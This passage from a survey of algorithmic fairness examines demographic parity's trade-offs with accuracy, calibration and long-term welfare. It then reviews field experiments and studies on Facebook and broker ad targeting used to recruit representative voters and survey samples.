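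They also conclude that refinement reduces the "cost of fairness", which seems to contradict the table, but they use a different baseline. They measure from the best total achievable with the true probabilities, whereas the table measures from the best total the same tool could achieve without parity. If 0.8 and 0.3 are the true probabilities, the best achievable total is 320, and their measure gives 160 for a tool with no data and 50 for one that has the score. But the tool with no data would fall 160 short with or without a parity rule. Their measure is useful for deciding whether to pay for better data, and the table's is the right one for deciding whether to impose parity on a tool already in use.

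### A lower bound on errors

When base rates differ, parity forces even a perfect tool to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower bound on them. An error is either selecting somebody who lacks the trait or rejecting somebody who has it. Under parity,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference between the two base rates

A group's selection rate differs from its base rate only because of errors. Each wrong selection raises the selection rate and each wrong rejection lowers it, so the two rates differ by at most the group's error rate. Under parity, groups A and B have the same selection rate. A's base rate differs from that shared rate by at most A's error rate, and B's base rate differs from it by at most B's error rate. The two base rates therefore differ by at most the sum of the error rates.

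Some systems meet the bound exactly. For example, with 800 places and perfect foresight, the training scheme rejects 50 people in A who would benefit and selects 50 in B who would not. The error rate is 5% in each group, and the two rates add up to the 10-point difference in base rates.

With 400 places and the ordinary score, the bound is not very informative. Under parity, the error rate is 33% in each group, so the two rates sum to 66 points, far above the bound of 10. But even the single threshold has error rates of 27% and 29%, mostly because the scheme has too few places and the score is noisy. The bound would therefore be a misleading estimate of how much effectiveness a real system loses under parity. It matters most for accurate tools with plenty of places.

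The bound also doesn't determine which group bears the errors. At least one group must have an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error rate can be small even if the rate for a minority is large. Suppose group B were only 5% of the population, and a perfect tool were adjusted to match A's selection rate by changing only its decisions about B. The tool would have to make errors on 10% of group B, but on only 0.5% of the whole population.

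Partial parity weakens the bound. By the same proof, if the designer tolerates a 4-point gap in selection rates, the error rates must add up to at least 6 points.

### Conflicts with other standards

*Equalized odds* is a stricter form of equal opportunity: selection rates must match among unqualified people as well as among qualified ones. If a system selects a fraction t of the qualified people and a fraction f of the unqualified ones, and the group's base rate is b, then

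selection rate = f + b(t − f)

Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same in every group, so groups with different base rates are selected at different rates. With t at 60%, f at 20% and base rates of 45% and 35%, the system selects 38% of one group and 34% of the other. The selection rates can match only if t equals f, which makes the system no better than a lottery.

Parity conflicts just as directly with calibration. The average of a calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. A designer can still keep a calibrated score and reach parity in the decisions by using a different threshold for each group, as the training scheme does. Among the people selected, 80% of those from A then succeed, compared with 55% of those from B. Anyone who compared these figures without knowing about the thresholds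 might conclude that people from B do worse in general, even though applicants with the same score do equally well in both groups.

Equal opportunity by itself can be compatible with parity, but it can also reduce total effectiveness more than parity does. In the training scheme, it would give 184 places to A and 216 to B, reaching about 33% of the people in each group who would benefit. The expected total is 262 successes, eight fewer than under parity, because 77% of the people in B who would benefit have a score of 0.3, compared with 47% in A. To reach the same fraction in both groups, the scheme has to select many more low scorers from B.

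Equalized odds and calibration also conflict with each other. Mitchell and colleagues recount the best-known dispute, over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as others to have been labelled high risk. The developer replied that people labelled high risk were rearrested at about the same rate whatever their race. Both findings were correct. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no tool can satisfy both standards, so demographic parity is not unique in conflicting with other fairness standards.

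### Parity without fair treatment

Dwork and colleagues give three cases in which a system meets parity and still treats people unfairly. Two were described earlier, the firm that deliberately interviews weak minority candidates and the advertiser who shows a product to the likely buyers in one group and the unlikely buyers in another. In the third, which involves no bad intent, one culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and another steers them towards finance. A recruiter who looks for talent among economics students from both groups may hire equal fractions of each and still miss the best people in the first group.

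In the training scheme, if an official fills all of B's 200 places with low scorers, parity still holds, but B gets 60 successes instead of 110.

These cases prove that parity is not sufficient for fairness, but not that requiring it is a mistake. The recruiter's problem is poor information about one group, which better data could fix. The advertiser's trick fails if parity applies to the people who respond. Dwork and colleagues themselves propose a way to keep parity while protecting individuals. Their method requires similar treatment for similar people within each group, but relaxes that requirement between groups. It then matches members of the disadvantaged group as closely as possible with members of the other group, and bases their treatment on that of their matches. This makes it much harder to pick the wrong people on purpose.

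They also give an example of what can go wrong without parity. A lender shows an attractive loan offer to people with high credit scores and a worse one to people with low scores. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A hostile lender could replace the worse offer with a message designed to drive people away. It would lose nearly all its minority customers and keep about 90% of the rest, while still treating people with similar scores alike.

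### When parity harms the group it is meant to help

Some critics object to parity even when everyone applies it in good faith. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that such formal constraints can hurt the groups they are meant to protect, and that it is often better to treat people with similar risks alike. Their central point, known as the problem of *infra-marginality*, is that selection rates can differ between groups that face the same threshold, because a rate counts everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. In the training scheme, the rates of 30% and 10% come from a single standard, so the gap alone is not evidence of discrimination.

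Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate the harm with diabetes screening, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds about 1.5%. That threshold selects 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of White patients, or about 85% overall. To screen 85% of every group, a clinic would have to lower the threshold for White patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. Some White patients would then undergo tests that do them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss tests they need.

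The example is convincing for screening, but it depends on two features that many targeting systems lack. Tests are not scarce, so nobody has to miss one for somebody else to have one, and people below the threshold are better off unselected. A place on a training scheme is scarce and nearly always welcome, so parity there transfers successes from A to B and lowers the total, instead of harming both. The same researchers accept that scarcity changes the problem, and write of their simulation of court rides that no single choice is correct, because it depends on how people weigh total appearances against the racial mix.

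Parity moves places towards whichever group the single threshold selects less often. That is usually the disadvantaged group when the score measures the ability to repay a loan, but it may well be the advantaged group when the score measures need, as with diabetes risk or emergency aid. A parity rule for an aid programme could therefore take help away from the poorer group.

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, judge parity by its effect on social welfare. They measure welfare with a standard family of formulas that has an adjustable parameter, α. When α is zero, only total welfare matters, and as α rises, the formula gives more weight to gains for people who have little. They prove that parity is optimal only if, at equal selection rates, the last person selected from each group adds the same amount to social welfare.

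The training scheme shows how special that condition is. Suppose everyone in A starts with a welfare of 2 and everyone in B with 1, and a place raises a person's welfare by their chance of benefiting. When α is 1, the formula adds up the logarithms of people's welfare. Giving a place to a high scorer in A adds 0.34, more than the 0.26 from a low scorer in B, so the original split of 300 and 100 is still best. When α is 2, the gains are 0.14 and 0.23, and B should get all 400 places. Neither value of α makes equal rates optimal. If scores vary gradually, some value of α often does make parity optimal, but there is no obvious reason to pick that value. Parity is easier to defend as a simple rule that outsiders can check than as the best allocation.

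### Effects over time

So far we have counted only immediate successes. Liu and colleagues study how lending rules affect borrowers afterward. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. A bank loses the whole loan if a borrower defaults but earns only interest if the borrower repays, so Liu and colleagues assume that the bank refuses some people whose scores would rise on average if they received a loan. Lending a little more to a disadvantaged group therefore raises its average score, but lending much more lowers it because too many of the additional borrowers default.

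Under parity, the bank raises the common lending rate until a further increase would no longer add to its profit. Each group is weighted by its size, so the larger group has more influence on the rate. Suppose the bank gains 1 unit from each repayment and loses 4 on each default, while a borrower gains 50 points for repaying and loses 100 for defaulting. In group A, 80% of applicants have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 20% have a 0.5 chance. In group B, 20% have a 0.9 chance, 20% have a 0.75 chance and 60% have a 0.5 chance.

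| Rule | B's share of applicants | Lending rate | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parity | Any | 80% in A, 20% in B | +7.0 points |
| Parity | Under 25% | 80% in both | −0.5 points |
| Parity | 25% to 67% | 40% in both | +9.5 points |
| Parity | Over 67% | 20% in both | +7.0 points |

If B is a small minority, the bank keeps lending to 80% of A and lends to 80% of B as well. Half of the additional loans to B's weakest applicants fail, and B would have been better off without the rule. If B is medium-sized, the bank starts lending to the applicants with a 0.75 chance of repaying, who benefit on average, but it halves the share of A that gets loans. If B is a large majority, the rule is pure levelling down, because the bank stops lending to most of A and nothing changes for B.

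Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, parity can either help or harm the disadvantaged group. Neither parity nor equal opportunity is always better, since each can harm a group in settings where the other helps it. They propose choosing the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on the bank's losses. In the invented example, with 800 applicants from A and 200 from B, the bank earns 340 units without any rule. Parity costs it 130 units and lowers B's scores. Lending to the 40 people in B with a 0.75 chance of repaying costs 10 units and raises B's average gain from 7 to 9.5 points. This is clearly better than parity if the bank can predict the effects of its loans, which is difficult.

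Parity looks better when the bank underestimates B, because the bank then lends too little to B and additional loans have more room to help. The long-run effects of advertising could also favour parity. Liu and colleagues mention that computer advertisements in the 1980s targeted men, which arguably contributed to the gender gap in computing. An advertiser that targets the group that is already more interested can help to preserve the difference in interest. Their model covers only one round of decisions and assumes that being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score, so it cannot be used to estimate how large such effects are.

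### Biased records

The calculations above assume that the recorded target is correct. If the records are biased, the calculated loss in effectiveness from parity is wrong too. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of lenders who count only loans repaid through banks. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, used informal lending more, so these records understate how reliably their members repay.

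Suppose that group B in the training scheme, like group A, really has 300 people with a 0.8 chance of success, but faulty records give 200 of them a score of 0.3. Parity still appears to reduce the number of successes by 50. The true reduction is about 39, because some of the people with low scores who gain places really have a 0.8 chance. If the scheme corrected the records, it could fill 200 places in each group with people who have a 0.8 chance, and parity would not reduce the number of successes.

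Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, cite the real-world example of a health-care algorithm that gave the same risk score to patients whose actual health risks differed by race. But bias in the records does not automatically justify parity. Equal selection rates are a natural correction if the groups' true base rates are equal, but may correct too much or too little if they are not. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to change the target, for instance by predicting arrests for violent crimes, which they regard as less distorted by policing than arrests for minor ones. That is the better remedy where a less distorted target exists, but they acknowledge that often none does.

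### Systems below the frontier

A system must trade accuracy for fairness only if it already makes the best use of its information. Liang and colleagues define a *fairness-accuracy frontier*, the set of results that no system using the same data could improve on in both fairness and accuracy. A system below the frontier can become fairer and more accurate at once. They measure fairness by the gap between groups' error rates, whereas demographic parity compares selection rates, so their results do not apply directly to it.

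The shape of their frontier depends on the data. The data are *group-balanced* if each group has a lower error rate than the other under the algorithm that is most accurate for it. In that case, fairness can never justify a change that makes errors more common in both groups. The data are *group-skewed* if one group has the higher error rate even under its own best algorithm, perhaps because hospitals keep poorer records on its members. Narrowing the gap beyond a certain point then means more errors for everyone. Some people would accept that for the sake of equality, though it is hard to see what the worse-served group would gain. The paper also proves that if a designer may use group membership, banning any other useful input makes things worse by every standard that values both accuracy and fairness.

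For selection rates, the closest equivalent comes from American discrimination law. If a company's policy selects one group less often than another, the company can defend it as a business necessity. A plaintiff can respond with a *less discriminatory alternative*, a policy that serves the company equally well with a smaller gap. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the limits of searching for such alternatives.

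Utility here is the fraction of qualified people selected minus a weighted fraction of unqualified people selected, so a perfect system scores 1. If a rule's utility is below a certain cutoff, some other rule selects the groups at equal rates with at least the same utility, but above the cutoff, eliminating the gap must reduce utility. With the training scheme's group sizes and base rates, and equal weights, the cutoff is about 0.92. The single threshold scores 0.33, so some rule would eliminate the gap without reducing utility.

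But finding such a rule may require knowing who will benefit. With only the two scores, the scheme cannot avoid losing 50 successes. Laufer and colleagues stress that a plaintiff who has seen the results can nearly always construct a better rule that the company could not have identified beforehand. They therefore suggest asking whether the company made a reasonable search with the data it had.

Deciding whether a less discriminatory rule exists is provably NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But an efficient method can get close to the best answer when the designer knows the relevant probabilities. A company that missed a good alternative is therefore more likely to have lacked information than computing power.

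A more serious problem is that an alternative can satisfy the company and narrow the gap while leaving customers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. A lender and its borrowers may weigh defaults differently, as in Liu and colleagues' model. Laufer and colleagues show that a designer can guard against this without knowing exactly how customers weigh mistakes, because an alternative that improves utility at both ends of a range of weights also improves it at every weight in between.

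They also tested a simple search. They trained 10,000 slightly different versions of each model, drew up to 100 at a time, picked the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of data and checked it on another. On a standard dataset for predicting whether people earn over $50,000, the search narrowed the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, with no significant loss of utility. For logistic regression, it narrowed the gap by 1.7 points, but utility fell. For random forests, the most accurate type of model, utility rose slightly, but the gap was wide and narrowed by less than a point. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the gap was tiny to begin with, the search made no significant difference. Searching among near-identical models can therefore sometimes reduce disparity without reducing utility, but it is unlikely to close a large gap.

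## Field experiments: advertising to a representative public in two cities

In 2019, Gelauff and colleagues measured specificity by running real ad campaigns in Durham and Greensboro, where residents were voting on public projects such as new sidewalks and park renovations.

### How the campaigns worked

In each city, several Facebook campaigns ran the same advertisement in parallel, each with its own audience and budget. Residents who clicked went to a voting page, and a code in the link recorded which campaign had brought them. They chose a district, registered, voted, and then saw a survey about their background. At least 75% of voters in each demographic group completed the survey.

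The Durham campaigns cost $8,617 and produced 727,170 impressions. The Greensboro campaigns cost $9,682 and produced 1,015,204. The researchers collected 4,920 English-language surveys in Durham and 3,584 in Greensboro. These totals include residents who came to vote without clicking an advertisement, so dividing spending by surveys would understate the cost of a vote.

The campaigns bid for clicks, as Facebook recommended. The researchers did not install the tracking code that would have let Facebook see who finished voting, because they did not want to share private data. Facebook's system could therefore learn who tended to click, but not who tended to vote.

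The researchers were testing tools and did not also try to reach parity. In Durham, they began with four campaigns, one for the general population and one that excluded anybody with college experience. The other two targeted users whom Facebook associated with African American or Hispanic culture, using their interests and a "multicultural affinity" category that Facebook inferred from activity on the site. When the results were poor, a Facebook support agent suggested using the affinity category alone. A campaign that did this for African Americans reached a specificity of only 0.09, though the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.37 because so few people voted.

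The researchers then used North Carolina's public list of registered voters, which records race and age. They uploaded the African American voters in Durham as a custom audience and asked Facebook to build a lookalike audience from them. In Greensboro, five campaigns used voter lists to target three age groups, African American voters and all other voters. A sixth targeted everybody in the city outside those audiences.

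### Which audiences were precise enough

To reach parity for a group, a city needs at least one campaign whose specificity is as high as the group's share of the population.

| Audience | Population share | Specificity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Durham** | | | |
| No college experience | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.20 |
| Hispanic interest and affinity | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| African American interest and affinity | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.27 |
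| Lookalike of African American voters | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.08 to 0.39 |
| List of African American voters | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.79 |
| **Greensboro** | | | |
| List of African American voters | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| List of voters aged 18 to 44 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| List of voters aged 45 to 64 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| List of voters aged 65 and over | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.99 |

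The voter lists passed easily. Among the other audiences, only the African American interest and affinity campaign fell clearly short of the population share. Gelauff and colleagues also describe the education, Hispanic and lookalike audiences as having low specificity, but the intervals for all three include the population share, so chance could explain the shortfalls. The lookalike interval is so wide that it must be based on only about 30 surveys. Still, the estimates for these audiences are no higher than the population shares, so there is no sign that the targeting helped.

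Voters chose whether to take the survey, which could bias the results, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion about the affinity campaign. If only 75% of African American voters completed the survey and everyone else did, the campaign's true specificity would be 0.26 instead of 0.21. Even if the survey figure were at the top of its interval, the same correction would raise it only to 0.33, still below 0.37. The Hispanic figure is less certain because it may rest only on the English-language surveys, which would leave out voters who answered in Spanish.

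The affinity campaign made Durham's electorate less representative. The city's own outreach brought in a higher proportion of African Americans than the advertisements did, so the voters added by the campaign lowered African Americans' overall share.

Voter lists avoid this problem but cannot reach unregistered residents. Greensboro's sixth campaign could reach them, but Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that spending money on it undid much of the balance the lists had created. The evidence also comes from only two cities in the same state.

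### Votes per dollar

In Durham, the interest and affinity campaign had higher specificity than the general campaign but won fewer African American votes per dollar, so it must have won far fewer votes per dollar overall.

The experiment doesn't show why. Gelauff and colleagues suggest that Facebook might charge more for small or racially defined audiences, to protect privacy or to discourage people from exploiting vulnerable groups. People in the affinity audience may also have clicked without voting. The voter-list campaign produced more African American votes per dollar than the general one and had a much higher specificity. People on a voter list have already registered for one kind of election, so they may be more willing to take part in another. Timing could matter too, because the list campaign started later than the general one.

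In Greensboro, votes per dollar differed more than sixfold between the list of African American voters and the list of all other voters, but Gelauff and colleagues do not state in their text which list did better. Either way, a city that divided its money by population would end up far from parity. Suppose Greensboro spent 41% of its budget on African American voters and 59% on everybody else, and each campaign drew votes only from the group it targeted. African Americans would cast about 10% of the votes if their list had the lower rate, and about 81% if it had the higher one.

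A lower rate among African Americans would help explain why about 30% of the survey takers from the African American campaigns were not African American, even though the state had recorded everybody on those lists as African American. Facebook's matching seems to have been good, since the age lists had specificities of 0.91 to 1.00. But if 7% of the money spent on an African American list went on people of other races, and they produced six times as many votes per dollar, African Americans would cast 69% of the votes, which is the Durham figure. There are other explanations, such as voters passing the link on to friends.

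Accurate targeting by race and age did not produce a balance of men and women. Women made up between 54% and 61% of four of the Greensboro lists but cast between 74% and 86% of the votes from them. On the list of young voters, women were underrepresented, making up 59% of the list but casting 49% of the votes. Facebook also divided spending unevenly within the lists. The share of spending on each combination of age and gender ranged from about 0.4 to 1.6 times that group's share of the list.

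A city could correct the gender gap by running separate campaigns for men and women, but narrower campaigns seem to cost more. Gelauff and colleagues tested this with Greensboro's African American list. They ran one campaign for the whole list at about $100 a day, then split the list at random into four campaigns at $25 a day each. The average cost per click rose and became more variable. When they returned to the full list for six days, the cost fell to about its earlier level, so the increase was not caused by people tiring of the advertisement. The test covered only one list and measured clicks, not votes, but it gives a city a reason to avoid running a separate campaign for every combination of race, age and gender. A later simulation on the Greensboro data takes this into account.

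### Lookalike audiences

Lookalike audiences could in principle reach unregistered residents, because Facebook can include people who resemble the voters on a list but are not on it. In Greensboro, the researchers created separate lookalikes from lists of young, middle-aged, older, male, female, African American and other voters. Facebook selected the 5% or 10% of people in the country who were most similar to the voters on each list, and the researchers then limited the campaigns to those in Greensboro.

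Too few people voted through these campaigns to measure specificity from the surveys, but Facebook reported spending, impressions and clicks by gender.

| Share going to men | Lookalike of female voters | Lookalike of male voters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| Impressions | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Clicks | 65.5% | 58.9% |

An all-female list and an all-male list produced almost the same audience, and the female list led to a higher share of male clicks than the male list did. The age lists had slightly more effect. People aged 18 to 44 made up 84% of clicks in the lookalike audience based on young voters and 61% in the lookalike audience based on the oldest. Gelauff and colleagues call the results for both traits indistinguishable, which is fair for gender but a little overstated for age.

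A larger experiment in the same period had the opposite result. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters, varying the proportion of men, and used the smallest lookalike size, 1% of the national population. Over 99% of the people who saw the advertisement were men when the list was all male, and over 96% were women when it was all female.

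The difference in size probably explains much of this. A 10% lookalike is ten times as large, so it includes many people who resemble the list only weakly. Location may matter even more. Facebook looks for "common qualities" among the people on a list, and the listed voters all lived in Greensboro. A tenth of the American population is over 30 million people, so if Facebook treated living in Greensboro as a common quality, the lookalike could have included nearly everybody there, whatever their gender. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that location can strongly affect a related tool. When they built an audience from Facebook's own employees, 47% of deliveries went to California, compared with 2% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

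They also tested race, using North Carolina voters. Facebook doesn't report race, so they compared its estimates of how many people a campaign could reach with and without certain voters. A lookalike built from 10,000 Black voters included about 61% of a large sample of Black voters but only 16% of a similar sample of White ones. In a city that was 37% Black and 63% White, an audience with those inclusion rates would be about 69% Black. That is far above the 21% for Durham's lookalike, but it describes the people eligible to see an advertisement, while the Durham figure describes those who voted. The estimate also covers only voters in one state, who were a small part of the national audience.

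Most of these experiments tested a variant called Special Ad Audiences, which Facebook introduced for housing, job and credit advertisements after a discrimination lawsuit. The variant did not use age, gender, postcode or several other profile fields, but its audiences were still heavily skewed. The audience built from an all-male list was over 95% men, and the one built from an all-female list was 91% women. The audience built from a list of Black voters included 62% of the Black sample and 12% of the White sample. Removing demographic fields therefore did little to stop an advertiser from reproducing the skew of a list, and a platform can find many members of a group without using a field that records the group.

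### Traits that users report and traits that platforms infer

The African American affinity category also performed poorly outside Durham. In *Missing the Target?*, Sances (2019) used Facebook advertisements to recruit survey respondents and asked them about the traits that Facebook had supposedly targeted. A campaign using the category in Memphis, Tennessee, recruited 547 people, of whom only 23.4% identified as Black. Because Memphis is majority Black, the shortfall was larger than Durham's.

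A campaign that excluded Facebook's affinity groups recruited 176 people, and 93% identified as White. The two results are consistent if Facebook put most of the city's active Black users in the affinity category, along with many White users. As in Durham, White users may also have responded more often. Careless answers from people rushing for a chance to win the survey's gift card probably don't explain the result, because they would have affected every trait, and the results for other traits were good.

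Facebook's targeting was most accurate for age. Among people whom Facebook had targeted as 18 to 24, 91% reported an age in that range, and the campaign for people aged 25 and over was 99.8% accurate. Sances attributes this to users entering their own date of birth, whereas Facebook has to infer affinity from their activity. However, Facebook's education category also drew on users' profiles, and the campaign for people with a bachelor's degree was only 74% accurate. Among people targeted as Democrats, 59% identified with the party or leaned towards it.

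Targeting Black neighbourhoods instead of Black users worked less well in practice than in principle, as Facebook's location targeting was much less reliable for neighbourhoods than for cities. Sances chose 12 Memphis postcodes where at least 75% of residents were African American, but only 44% of the people recruited lived in them. Campaigns aimed at whole cities were about 97% accurate on average, excluding Atlanta, where accuracy was 82%.

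A much larger study supports the finding that basic traits are classified accurately. According to a University of Oxford summary, a survey of over 133,000 Facebook users in several countries found that Facebook had correctly classified sex, age and region for about 86% to 93% of them, with the fewest errors for sex and the most for region.

Facebook's racial categories contained real information about race. For *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice* (2024), Matthew, Miller and Tucker bought national campaigns in August 2017 that reached over 531,000 users in their twenties. Across 192 media markets, advertisements aimed at a racial or ethnic affinity group reached more people where more members of that group lived. But this strong correlation across markets could exist even if Facebook misclassified many individuals. For example, the category for Black users could contain two White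 users for every Black one and still be largest where the Black population was largest.

The accuracy of the inference also varied by region. Relative to the local Black population, campaigns aimed at African American affinity reached more people in states where slavery was legal in 1861. Matthew and colleagues attribute this to Black and White users in those states differing more in the cultural content they engaged with, which made Black users easier to identify. North Carolina and Tennessee are among those states, so the poor results in Durham and Memphis came from places where Facebook identified Black users relatively easily. The category may have missed more Black users in other regions.

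Inferring race from names and addresses would also be much riskier in a city like Durham than using a list that records race. Only about half of the people whom BISG labelled Black in Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's test were Black. If the others on such a list produced six times as many votes per dollar, Black residents would cast only 14% of the votes from that list.

### Commercial audience segments

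Advertisers without their own list can buy audiences such as "males 25–54" from data brokers, companies that track browsing across many websites. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, compared brokers' labels with what people had told a survey panel about themselves. They also asked six buying platforms, which choose the data and websites for an advertiser, to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia.

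| Target | Average accuracy | Share of internet users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (brokers) | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Men aged 25 to 54 (brokers) | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Aged 18 to 24 (brokers) | 10.7% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25 to 34 (brokers) | 25.7% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35 to 44 (brokers) | 32.0% | 18% | 1.77 |
| Men aged 25 to 54 (buying platforms) | 59% | 26.5% | 2.23 |

Brokers' gender labels were on average no better than chance. The best broker was right 62.7% of the time and the worst 25.7%. One reason is that people share computers. Accuracy was 37% in households with children and 51% in those without. The comparison with chance assumes that about half the people in the test were men, so the true performance could be somewhat better if more of them were women.

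The buying platforms did much better, though their accuracy ranged from 40% to 72%. Neumann and colleagues could not explain the improvement. The platforms may have chosen better data or websites, and the two tests checked people's traits against different sources.

For ordinary display advertisements, the full targeting service raised the cost per impression by a factor of 2.51, while the buying platforms raised accuracy by a factor of 2.23. An advertiser using targeting would therefore have reached about 11% fewer men aged 25 to 54 per dollar than one buying impressions at random. The same problem arose in Durham. For video advertisements, which are expensive even without targeting, the cost rose by a factor of only 1.58, so targeting would have reached about 41% more of these men per dollar. The costs are industry averages and the tests date from 2016, so neither percentage is a reliable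 guide for a campaign today.

A better source of data can make targeting more effective. Neumann and Tucker, in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, studied advertisers trying to reach people who make decisions about information technology. Demographic data that a company had collected itself worked better than segments bought from brokers, as did information about the page on which the advertisement appeared. Similarly, in Durham, a list of known people worked better than the traits that Facebook had inferred.

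### Recruiting survey samples by quota

Survey researchers face almost the same problem as the two cities, because they want respondents who match a population. Many now recruit them through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They typically divide the population into cells, such as young women in one region, and run a campaign for each.

*When Quotas Meet Algorithms* (Weiss, 2026) describes an Instagram campaign in December 2023 to recruit 1,000 Germans aged 18 to 29. The campaign gave equal daily budgets to eight audiences defined by age, gender and region. It aimed to recruit 480 women and 520 men, but recruited 172 women and 729 men.

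Meta knew users' gender well enough to aim at women, so imprecise targeting was probably not the main cause of the shortage of women. The advertisements aimed at women produced few interviews. After a week, Weiss moved money from the advertisements aimed at men to those aimed at women, but participation among women did not rise. Two days later, she switched off all the remaining advertisements aimed at men and again raised the budgets for those aimed at women. Recruitment of men fell, recruitment of women still did not rise, and the total number of respondents dropped.

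The campaign cost €1,495, or €1.63 for each usable interview. Weiss could have met the gender quota by keeping all 172 women and discarding most of the men, which would have left about 358 interviews at roughly €4.17 each. Stopping the men's advertisements earlier would have lowered the cost, but the sample would still have been small.

The other quotas came out better. The age groups were close to their targets, although 27% of respondents lived in East Germany, compared with a target of 16%. A disproportionate share of respondents also supported the radical-right party Alternative für Deutschland. Weiss removed the image that had attracted most of them, a picture of the parliament building and the German flag. Participation fell sharply, but the share of right-wing respondents did not. Matching a population on age and gender therefore does not guarantee that the people recruited share its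 opinions, which matters when a city uses advertisements to bring in voters.

Quotas have worked better elsewhere. For *Survey sampling in the Global South using Facebook advertisements*, Rosenzweig, Bergquist and colleagues (2025) recruited 5,168 people in Mexico, 1,528 in Kenya and 3,277 in Indonesia. After weighting, the samples had little gender bias in any country. The largest differences from the census were in age and education, partly because people who had not finished secondary school were much less likely to use Facebook. In Kenya, quotas reduced the education gap but did not eliminate it.

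In Indonesia, they compared the Facebook sample with one from a commercial online panel. The Facebook sample was less biased on education and cost a fraction as much. But weighting was an important part of this success, and a city cannot weight its residents' votes.

### The tools available in 2026

An advertiser could still repeat the most successful part of the Durham experiment, but not every other part. Facebook has removed its affinity categories but still offers custom audiences built from uploaded lists. It also still offers lookalike audiences, except for housing, employment and financial advertisements.

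Meta's advertiser guide *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, sets out the stricter rules for those three kinds of advertisement in the United States, Canada and Europe. Advertisers cannot target by gender or postcode, and generally have to include everyone aged 18 and over. In the United States and Canada, a target area must have a radius of at least 15 miles. The guide no longer mentions Special Ad Audiences.

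Advertisements about social issues, elections and politics have their own category, which does not restrict the choice of audience. A participatory budgeting vote might well belong in it, in which case an American city could still use a voter list. Meta stopped running political and social-issue advertisements in the European Union in October 2025, so a city there might not be able to advertise such a vote on Meta's platforms.

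Corpus and Koenecke note that advertisers on Google's search engine can target users Google labels male or female, but cannot directly target those whose gender it lists as unknown. Search engines have many such users, because people often search without logging in. A city that ran one campaign for men and one for women would miss them. For the state agency, Corpus and Koenecke therefore designed a set of campaigns that included unknown users. These campaigns reduced the skew compared with ignoring gender, and cost less than targeting only users labeled male or female.

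Automation has also weakened advertisers' control over how campaigns run. On Google, automated bidding can spend more or less than a campaign's daily budget, so the actual split between groups may differ from the planned one. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements*, reports that Meta has told some advertisers they will no longer be able to choose where in its apps an advertisement appears, or to exclude an app altogether. As of August 2026, Meta had not announced a date for the change. It would prevent a researcher from restricting a campaign to Instagram, as Weiss did to reach young adults. A city could still upload a voter list to determine who is eligible to see an advertisement, but it could no longer avoid an app where one group responds much more than another.

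## Simulations and algorithms: designing campaigns and auctions for parity

A city with accurate voter lists still has to decide how many campaigns to run, and whom to target and how much to spend in each. Greensboro's voters fall into 12 groups by race, age and gender. Running one campaign for each group could in principle bring them all to parity, but small campaigns seem to cost more per click, and very short lists threaten the privacy of the people on them. Gelauff and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that comes as close to parity as it can with only a few campaigns.

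### Dividing groups among a few campaigns

The algorithm divides n groups among at most k campaigns and sets each campaign's budget. The planner chooses a target γ between 0 and 1, and the algorithm maximises the number of groups whose share of votes is at least γ times their share of the population. If γ is 0.7, a group that makes up 10% of adults needs at least 7% of the votes to meet the target.

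When a campaign covers several groups, the platform decides how to split the money between them. Gelauff and colleagues assume that each group has a fixed weight and receives money in proportion to it, whichever other groups are in the campaign. Probabilistic pacing, a common way of spreading out a budget, would have this effect. Suppose a campaign with unlimited money would spend $3,000 on women and $2,000 on men. If its budget is $1,000, the platform enters the advertisement in a random fifth of the auctions, so it spends about $600 on women and $400 on men. The experiments by Ali and colleagues are evidence against the assumption, because the gender mix of their audiences changed with the budget instead of staying the same.

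Under the assumption,

votes from a group = budget × (group's weight ÷ total weight in the campaign) × group's votes per dollar

The fraction in brackets makes the problem hard, because adding a group to a campaign changes the fraction for every group already in it. The solution is to replace the budget with a *spending rate*, which is the campaign's budget divided by the total weight of its groups. Then

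votes from a group = spending rate × group's weight × group's votes per dollar

A group's votes now depend only on its own features and its campaign's spending rate. Fixing the total votes in advance removes the other ratio, each group's share of that total. Each group then needs a minimum spending rate to reach its target.

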